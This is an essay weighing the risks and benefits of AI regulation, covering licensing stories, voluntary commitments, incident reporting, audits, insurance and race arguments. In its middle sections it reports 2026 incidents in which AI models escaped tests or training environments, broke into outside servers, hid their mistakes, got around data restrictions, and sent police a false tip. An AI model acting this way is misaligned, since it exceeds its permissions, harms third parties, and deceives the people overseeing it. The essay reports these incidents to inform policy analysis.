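### Four stories about AI regulation

In 2023 a writer using the name 1a3orn published *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of four short stories about how strict regulation could make AI more likely to wipe out humanity. The stories are meant to illustrate patterns, not to make exact predictions, but 1a3orn expected more than one of the patterns to appear if governments passed heavy regulation.

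American governments have mostly not done so. In November 2026 California still had no safety standard that models had to meet before release and did not require audits, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. The stories are about licences, rationed computing power and bans, so most of the evidence for or against them must come from older industries.

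In one story, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests have missed. Her manager orders her to drop the question and fix the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos and piercings, because the regulator will not approve the model otherwise. Everyone in the story knows the rules are out of date. 1a3orn offers a real-world comparison, the ethics boards that review research on human subjects.

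American reactor construction gives this story some support, since its managers became preoccupied with inspections. Drug approval is evidence against it, because the FDA made companies run the controlled trials that mattered most, which they had often avoided. But doctors broadly agreed on how to find out whether a drug worked. 1a3orn thinks there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as people working on it, which would make a misdirected rule much more likely. SB 53 can't test the story because each developer writes its own safety framework. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are a better test, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August, and nobody has measured whether they divert safety researchers from more useful work.

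In another story, a regulator favours organisations that its officials already understand. It refuses to let a small group use enough computing power for a harmless experiment on how AI models work inside, but approves requests from defence contractors and large AI companies, whose needs fit its forms. 1a3orn compares this to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an American law that makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. As enforced, the law gives oil and gas projects exemptions that many similar renewable energy projects lack.

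Small encryption companies had a similar problem in the 1990s because they lacked specialist export lawyers. But legislators can favour small firms, as they did with the revenue threshold in SB 53 and the lower fines in the AI Act. No AI law rations computing power, so nobody has tested the story directly. The secret federal review framework comes closest, because officials explained it to invited companies and largely left out open-source developers.

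In the most drastic scenario, a hit film in which an AI kills everyone on Earth frightens the US government into shutting down the country's AI companies and banning large clusters of chips. Researchers move abroad, and within one to four years the technology returns to its earlier level, but in countries that care less about safety. The safety research done in America in the meantime turns out to be useless because it used systems that were too weak.

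Foreign developers did advertise for Anthropic's customers after the June order, and an American encryption company did fund Chinese government scientists in the 1990s, but neither episode shows that a whole industry moved. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT is evidence against such a move, since OpenAI answered the regulator's concerns so that it could return to the market. A government can influence foreign companies that want access to its large market, but it loses that influence if it bans them outright. No country has tried a ban like the one in the story. 1a3orn also assumes that other governments would be careless, but China already reviews AI services before their release.

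In the last story, a law bans unlicensed models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This outlaws every useful model that people can download and run themselves, so everyone has to buy from a few large companies. Those companies' profits double, and eventually three of them make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States.

The American airline board let in no new major carrier for more than thirty years, which shows how well licensing can protect established firms. AI policy has so far moved in a different direction. The state laws put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, the federal review framework leaves out downloadable models, and the June order took a leading company's best product off the market. A law that required a licence to train a model would test whether licensing protects established firms in AI too, but no American government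 has passed one.

### Two broader forecasts and their critics

*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another post from 2023, predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid an expensive new approval. The post cites the Boeing case, which supports the prediction well because Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. American AI developers don't currently need such an approval. The EU will soon provide a partial test of the prediction, since companies there can escape the high-risk duties by leaving older systems largely unchanged.

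The post concedes that regulation of public health and the environment, despite its faults, is probably better than a free-for-all. One reader asked whether the post had named any way that regulating AI would be worse than not regulating it. Another expected most AI rules to be wasteful or neutral, but thought a single good one could be worth a great deal. A third pointed out that flying had become extremely safe under heavy regulation, even counting the 737 MAX. These replies are right that a list of things governments do badly doesn't show what would happen without regulation.

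*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) makes a stronger case based on incentives. Most victims of a worldwide catastrophe would live in other countries or in the future, so politicians would gain few votes by preventing it. They would gain more from building AI weapons and protecting organised groups at home. Tabarrok therefore expects governments to restrict civilian AI while racing to develop military AI, as they did with nuclear technology.

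Nuclear power supports the part of the forecast about civilian use, at least in the United States. The part about weapons is less relevant, because governments would have built nuclear weapons whether or not they regulated power stations. An arms race limits what regulation can achieve, but regulation did not cause the nuclear one. The June order was a brief example of the imbalance Tabarrok fears, because it took Mythos 5 away from people defending their own software. No AI law has restricted civilian development for long enough to test the rest of the forecast.

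Tabarrok also uses NEPA to argue that even very successful campaigns end up having bad results. The environmental movement of the 1970s won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed, and NEPA now slows the building of clean energy. This is a fair criticism of NEPA, but the same movement also won controls on air pollution, which have a much better record.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of AI regulation know it often goes wrong but support it because they expect the alternative to be worse, as a surgeon might attempt a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die. Richard Ngo, who was more sympathetic to Tabarrok, said he had seen little writing by these supporters on how captured regulation might increase the danger. He also thought that people who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent should not automatically support measures designed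 by people who put it at more than 80 per cent.

Suppose a strict law would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but add a 10-percentage-point risk of disaster from a tyrannical or incompetent government. Someone who put the risk of an AI catastrophe without the law at 80 per cent would expect the law to reduce the total risk to 50 per cent, while someone who put it at 10 per cent would expect the law to raise the total to 15 per cent. They could therefore disagree about the law even if they agreed completely about the effects of drug and nuclear regulation.

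Matthew Barnett, another commenter, used a similar comparison to estimate how much a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile for people alive today. About 0.7 per cent of people die each year, so he put the threshold at 0.7 percentage points. This is the drug lag argument on a much larger scale. That threshold is too high, because it assumes that AI would otherwise prevent every death in that year.

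Another objection was that companies are even more short-sighted than governments. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But buyers will pay less only for damage they will have to bear themselves. If an AI company expects most of the cost of a disaster to fall on strangers, its share price will not fully reflect the risk. Boeing's shareholders did bear a large part of the cost of the MAX crashes, and the company still took the risk.

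### Why a collection of failures can mislead

Scholars and journalists write more about rules that fail than about rules that work. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rules do net harm, and scholars study half of those but only one in fifty of the others. They will produce 25 studies of harmful rules and 19 of the rest. A reader of all 44 studies would conclude that most rules do harm, although 95 per cent of them don't.

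The eight cases have this bias, and so do those in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article that compares SB 1047 with earlier rules that failed to prevent harm or caused new harm. More cases chosen this way would not tell us how often regulation fails.

The bias does not always count against regulation. Some of the costs of regulation also go unrecorded, such as apps that it prevented anyone from building. But when weak rules lead to an accident, people usually remember it as an industrial disaster, not as a failure to regulate.

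### Conditions that recur

The cases are more useful for showing how rules go wrong, and several conditions recur. One is a duty with no clear stopping point, such as the requirement to keep radiation exposure from reactors "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Drug approval has a similar problem, because a cautious official can always ask for another study.

Regulators also depended on information from the companies they were checking. The FAA never saw the test in which a Boeing pilot called the failure of MCAS catastrophic. AI regulators are in a similar position. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident in May 2026 at RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian one.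 This may be partly because the law leaves it unclear which incidents companies have to report.

Weak enforcement did most damage to New York's hiring law, and it seems to have blunted parts of the GDPR too.

The June order shows the problem with having no published standard. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that when the government lifted the controls, it had still not told Anthropic why it had imposed them. The encryption rules did have a published number, but it was apparently arbitrary.

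Encryption is also the best example of a rule with no review date, since nobody was required to check whether 40 bits was still a sensible limit. SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring a state agency to report each year. But *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law is hard to update, even though, according to its own text, the law may go out of date.

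These conditions may be common in successful regulation too. The FAA relied on manufacturers during the decades when flying became so safe. To show that a condition causes failure, researchers would have to compare these rules with similar ones that worked. The case for blaming a condition is strongest where the record connects it directly to the harm, as with Boeing's undisclosed test.

### Where AI differs

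A clinical trial measures whether patients recover, and investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed. But general-purpose AI has no single use to test, and experts disagree about which of its dangers matter most. It also changes much faster than airliners or reactors. The "evidence dilemma" in the Carnegie paper by Ziosi and others is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but with much less time between the early stage and the late one.

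AI models can also do harm before anyone sells them. A drug in a laboratory cannot poison the public, and an unfinished reactor cannot melt down, so requiring approval before use prevents most of the harm. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested internally, so a review before release would have come too late. SB 53 did not cover the incident either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed.

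Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from each crash. That method works only if the worst accident leaves people able to learn from it, and these forecasts express concern about accidents that would not. Downloadable models are also harder to withdraw than aircraft or drugs, as encryption software was in the 1990s.

Finally, a country can protect its own passengers by refusing to let an unsafe aircraft land. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that governments can likewise regulate how people use AI at home, and have begun to, but that the usual methods work less well on the development of more capable systems around the world. A model developed under another country's rules could still be used to attack computers anywhere.

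## Weighing these failures against the case for outside oversight

Even an AI company run by careful and honest people may take more risk than the public would accept. Strangers would bear much of the harm from an accident, the company could not pay for the damage from a very large one, its rivals are in a hurry, and few people outside the company know enough to object. These are the main arguments for outside oversight. They show that self-regulation has dangers of its own, but not that any particular rule would reduce them.

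### Why good intentions may not be enough

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents of this kind from accidents with a product. A company whose product hurts its customers faces pressure from lawsuits and may also lose those customers. Strangers can sue too, but they have no business to take elsewhere.

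Lawsuits have a limit too, because a court can't take more than the company has. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to lose only $200 million, because a disaster would bankrupt it. A precaution that cost $300 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year but save the company only $100 million.

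Cautious leaders might pay for the precaution anyway, but a competitor that didn't would have $300 million more to spend on its next model. Real precautions can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in. Monitoring its models used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

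This kind of pressure can also change what careful people believe is safe. Barkett and colleagues describe this happening at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By the night before the disaster, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe. The managers who overruled them sincerely believed it was safe. A run of uneventful releases could mislead an AI company in the same way. The cases show how this drift can happen, but Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show how often it does, because they chose cases that ended in disaster.

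An outsider might notice the drift, but only if they understood the models well enough to judge them. People mostly learn to assess frontier models by building them, and Barkett and colleagues think the gap between developers and everyone else is widening every year. That gap is a good reason to make developers share what they know, but it also means a regulator may struggle to use the information.

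### What became of the companies' promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no way to check whether they kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had passed.

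The average company passed 53 per cent of the tests. Scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public agreements to share confidential safety information with the government.

A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence and had good reason to keep some security measures secret. Other scores were too generous. Companies that made no images, video or audio got full marks for labelling such content. Every company passed the test of reporting what its models could do, but these reports also help to advertise the models, so the commitments may have changed nothing about this reporting. The study's most useful finding is that, more than a year after most of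 the companies had signed, the public could not tell whether they had kept their commitments.

A company can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited this decision in November when it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its commitment to developing AI safely has not changed and that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. A company can reasonably argue for dropping such a promise, because pausing alone may only let a less careful rival overtake it. But if competition makes a promise too hard for one company to keep, that is an argument for a rule that binds all of them.

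### Acting without an order

Companies have also put safety ahead of speed when no regulator told them to. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped its staff from using a new model designed to work for long periods, because the model had failed in ways the company's tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company used these failures to design better tests. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

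OpenAI paused again after another model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. This pause lasted until 1 October.

These decisions are good evidence that AI companies will sometimes slow down voluntarily. But each pause followed a failure, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. It was also rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. The new version may well be stricter, but it doesn't need outside approval.

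Legal duties limit this freedom a little. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses the risks covered by Californian and European law. OpenAI can revise the framework but can't drop the legal duties behind it. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally, although the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests.

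### How long the public waited to hear

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, including cases in which models had hidden their mistakes or uploaded files to public websites. The earliest had happened the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the company's new timetable for such reports. OpenAI will publish an incident within six business days if it is ready to disclose, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, will take longer. Employees who think the company is wrong to keep an incident secret can appeal, but only to its senior leaders.

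Anthropic has had delays too. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes models that got around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and that it had notified every agency involved. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. A legal deadline that started when Anthropic discovered the tip would not have made the company discover it sooner.

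In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. It missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing records in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for the outside review improved the company's own search before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic deserves credit for arranging the review, but a less open company could have chosen not to.

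### An illustrative calculation

To decide whether a rule would improve on this record, one has to weigh the chance that it works against the chance that it does harm. The numbers here are invented to show the method. Suppose a rule has a 40 per cent chance of working, in which case it cuts expected harm by 20 per cent. It has a 30 per cent chance of misfiring, which raises expected harm by 10 per cent. Otherwise it does nothing. The expected change in harm is

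(0.4 × −20%) + (0.3 × 10%) + (0.3 × 0%) = −5%

If expected harm would otherwise be $10 billion a year, the rule prevents $500 million of it. The rule is worth having if it costs less than that, including the value of any useful products it delays.

If a misfire would instead raise harm by 30 per cent, the same calculation gives a net increase in harm of 1 per cent. The rule would leave harm unchanged on balance if a misfire raised it by about 27 per cent.

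The case for regulation is weaker if companies regulate themselves well, because the $10 billion is the harm that remains after their own precautions. If better self-regulation reduced it to $2 billion, the rule would prevent only $100 million a year and might no longer be worth its cost. Nobody knows the real probabilities for any AI rule, and we can't estimate them from past failures alone.

### Acting now or waiting

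Nobody could undo a catastrophe that killed millions of people, which is a strong reason to act before the evidence is complete. The harm from bad rules can also be hard to undo. The weak encryption that American export controls encouraged was still on web servers 15 years after the government relaxed them. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but it can't help people who died because the law kept a medicine from them. Regulating too late and regulating badly can both cause irreversible harm, though only a catastrophe could end any chance of learning from the mistake.

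Suppose a rule passed today would cut harm by 5 per cent, but after two more years of research lawmakers could write one that cut it by 11 per cent. If the danger is spread evenly over ten years, waiting reduces total harm by 8.8 per cent, because the better rule covers only the last eight years. Acting now reduces total harm by 5 per cent if nobody can change the rule, and by 9.8 per cent if lawmakers replace it with the better one after two years. Waiting is therefore better than passing a permanent rule, but worse than passing one that lawmakers will improve.

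The answer changes if the danger comes early. If four-fifths of it falls in the first two years, waiting reduces total harm by only 2.2 per cent, and even a rule that nobody can change reduces it by more. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have good reason to accept a cruder rule than people who expect it later. Also, waiting helps only if lawmakers learn something in the meantime, which is unlikely if developers keep most of the evidence to themselves.

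### Disclosure and incident reports

Requiring developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents reduces the information gap without prescribing how they build models. A mistaken disclosure rule is less likely to do serious harm than a mistaken technical standard. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what a company must do and what evidence would show it has done so. Including those details in the White House promises would have avoided much of the guesswork in scoring them.

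Companies may look less hard for problems they have to report. A company that expects a fine for every incident has little reason to search 481 million records. Barkett and colleagues suggest copying an American aviation scheme that accepts anonymous reports and does not punish the people who make them. That would encourage candour, but full immunity would also protect reckless companies. A compromise would protect prompt reports of near misses but let victims sue when an accident hurts them.

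Reports that explain how to exploit a weakness can create risks. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations in its October report partly for this reason. A regulator could receive the full details in confidence and publish a shorter version, as long as officials did not use confidentiality to hide their own mistakes.

### Audits and who pays for them

An independent auditor checks whether a company's reports are true. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticise it. In New York, some employers paid for audits of their hiring software and then declined to publish the results.

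Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access, and who can publish what they find. A public body could, for example, collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself, so no auditor would lose a client by writing a critical report. But that body would be an obvious target for lobbying, and it would still have to recruit from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies or hope to.

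Testing by outsiders can also cause accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published the incident and no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

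The four break-ins Anthropic found in its own records also happened in tests built by an outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Anthropic accepted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security, and said it had developed practices for outside testers. An audit law would need similar requirements, because more organisations would be handling powerful models with their safeguards off.

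### Liability and insurance

Making developers pay for the damage they cause doesn't require officials to know which precautions are best. It works poorly for disasters larger than the company can afford, but compulsory insurance could help. In the earlier example, an insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would need at least $1 billion a year in premiums, or $500 million if the company took the precaution. The company would save $500 million in premiums by spending $300 million, so it would take the precaution.

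This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays the same and the company has no financial reason to take it. The company may become even less careful than it was without insurance, because the insurer will pay for any disaster, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by inspecting companies, refusing to cover careless ones or making them pay part of each claim. Trout lists insurers that have done this well, and others that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

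Trout thinks insurance could make frontier AI safer, but only if governments design the requirement carefully. It should cover catastrophes instead of routine losses, and it should prohibit pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. It should also encourage a specialised insurer to form, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Because the developers in a mutual would share one another's losses, each would have a reason to watch the others.

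But if the leading developers owned the only insurer, they could set terms that kept newcomers out. A catastrophe could also be too large for any insurer to pay for. Trout works for a company that insures against AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, though the company did not fund the research.

### An expert agency

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States keeps regulating new technology with laws written for other purposes. One of their examples is the June order against Anthropic, which used export law. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and personal data. A permanent staff could learn from each incident and update detailed rules without a new act of Congress.

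Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed something closer to self-regulation, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without a law and an agency behind it, an AI version would be much weaker. Better Markets, a group they cite, doubts that FINRA polices brokers well enough even with that support.

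An expert agency would probably be better than a series of emergency orders, but it could fail as earlier agencies have. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected airlines from competition for decades, and the FDA has had more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. The wide remit that Ramzanali and Lenhart want would keep an agency from depending entirely on a few AI companies, but it would also give the agency many duties besides preventing catastrophes.

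### Review dates

A law that expires unless the legislature renews it can't survive just because everyone has forgotten it. In the illustrative calculation, the version of the rule whose misfires raised harm by 30 per cent increased expected harm by 1 per cent. Suppose that rule would otherwise last ten years, with the danger spread evenly across them, but a review after two years always repeals it if it has misfired. A misfire would then last only a fifth as long, and the rule would reduce expected harm by 6.2 per cent.

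Reviews can also remove good rules. If the review wrongly repealed a working rule one time in four, the reduction in expected harm would fall to 4.6 per cent, which is still better than having no review. But if companies could always persuade legislators to let a working rule expire after two years, the rule would raise expected harm by 0.2 per cent. A safer design might require an independent body to publish the evidence and the legislature to vote, but keep the rule in force until the legislature voted. That would stop good rules from lapsing through neglect, though a deadlocked legislature could leave a bad one in place.

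### A legal power to block releases

The June order showed that the American government was willing to stop the use of a model without a published standard for doing so. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A law could specify how dangerous a model must be before the government can block it, what evidence officials need, how long a block can last and how a developer can appeal.

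A clear procedure would make arbitrary orders less likely but might make blocks more common. Officials would have the same reasons for caution as the FDA, and might demand more and more tests. If each block expired unless officials justified it again to a court, the government would bear some of the burden of delay. But a very short limit might force officials to allow the release of a dangerous model before anyone understood it.

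A power over releases would also come too late for models that escape during training or testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that AI developers can't yet make these arguments as rigorously as those industries do. A legal requirement could therefore produce impressive documents that don't show that the training is safe.

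### Are weak rules a useful first step?

Some people who want governments to ban superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe also support much weaker rules in the meantime. Incident reports might alert the public to a danger, and regulators would need to know who was training powerful models before they could enforce a ban. Politicians who had voted for a mild law might find it easier to vote for a strict one.

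Others fear that a weak law would use up the time and political support needed for a strong one, or let legislators say they had already dealt with the problem. A badly placed rule could even reduce safety, as in the model where a weak standard for deployers leads the developer to cut back its own safety efforts.

Little evidence shows which effect is stronger. Psychologists have tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. Beaman and colleagues combined these experiments in 1983 and found mixed results, some in the opposite direction. Legislatures may also behave differently from individuals. Congress followed the drug law of 1938 with a much stricter one in 1962, but only after the thalidomide disaster. Illinois required audits after California had settled for transparency, but nobody has shown that California's law made this easier.

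OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports starting with safeguards that most people accept and strengthening them as AI improves. This could be sensible caution or a way to postpone stricter duties. The company's response to the next proposal will be better evidence of which it is than its support for the general idea. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, written in 2023, argued instead that Congress should start with the risk of extinction because both parties took it seriously, and that support would fade if legislators began with more divisive issues.

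The case for weak rules is strongest when they produce information that lawmakers will need later. An incident-reporting law does this even if no stricter law follows. The case is much weaker for a rule whose only benefit is that it might lead to another rule.

### Would regulation lose the race?

A common objection to any American AI rule is that it would help China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the policy behind this objection the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that deregulating gives a country a lasting lead, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that the lead makes the country safer.

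Abiri rejects the first because AI abilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, according to figures from 2025. On the second, he argues that clear rules can attract investment and that environmental standards helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. On the third, he argues that a race without rules would make every country less safe, including the leader, because it would make biological weapons easier to build and lead countries to deploy AI systems they could not control.

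His argument about innovation is the least convincing. Environmental rules may have helped electric cars, but the GDPR seems to have reduced both new apps and investment in young European companies. The speed at which AI spreads also weakens his case, because if foreign developers can soon match an American model, a rule that makes the American model safer gives only limited protection against theirs.

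Abiri is more convincing against the claim that any delay is too dangerous. If a country is six months ahead, a two-week safety test before each release will not erase its lead, although a two-year licensing process might. The objection about China is therefore a good reason to keep rules quick and to seek agreements with other countries, but it does not justify having no rules.

### Preparing society as well as restraining developers

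In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the debate concentrates too much on the models. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but think the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want a range of defences. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected of these.

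Better computer security is a good example of resilience, because it protects a hospital whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. It also doesn't require a regulator to predict which model will be dangerous. Many of the security experts Fried and Sabin mention thought basic precautions could have prevented many of the recent AI incidents. But resilience leaves potential victims to pay for their own defence, while the developer may be able to reduce the risk more cheaply. It would also help little against a disaster nobody could survive.

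Kapoor and colleagues are open to changing existing institutions. They point out that slow clinical trials could hold up new medicines even if AI discovered them quickly, and they want researchers to ask how to make trials faster. They accept that slowing AI can give people useful time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

If society changes more slowly than the models, governments will have more time to correct bad rules and less reason to adopt drastic ones. The incidents of 2026 are a partial exception, because the models broke into other organisations' computers before their developers had released them, so slow adoption could not delay the break-ins.
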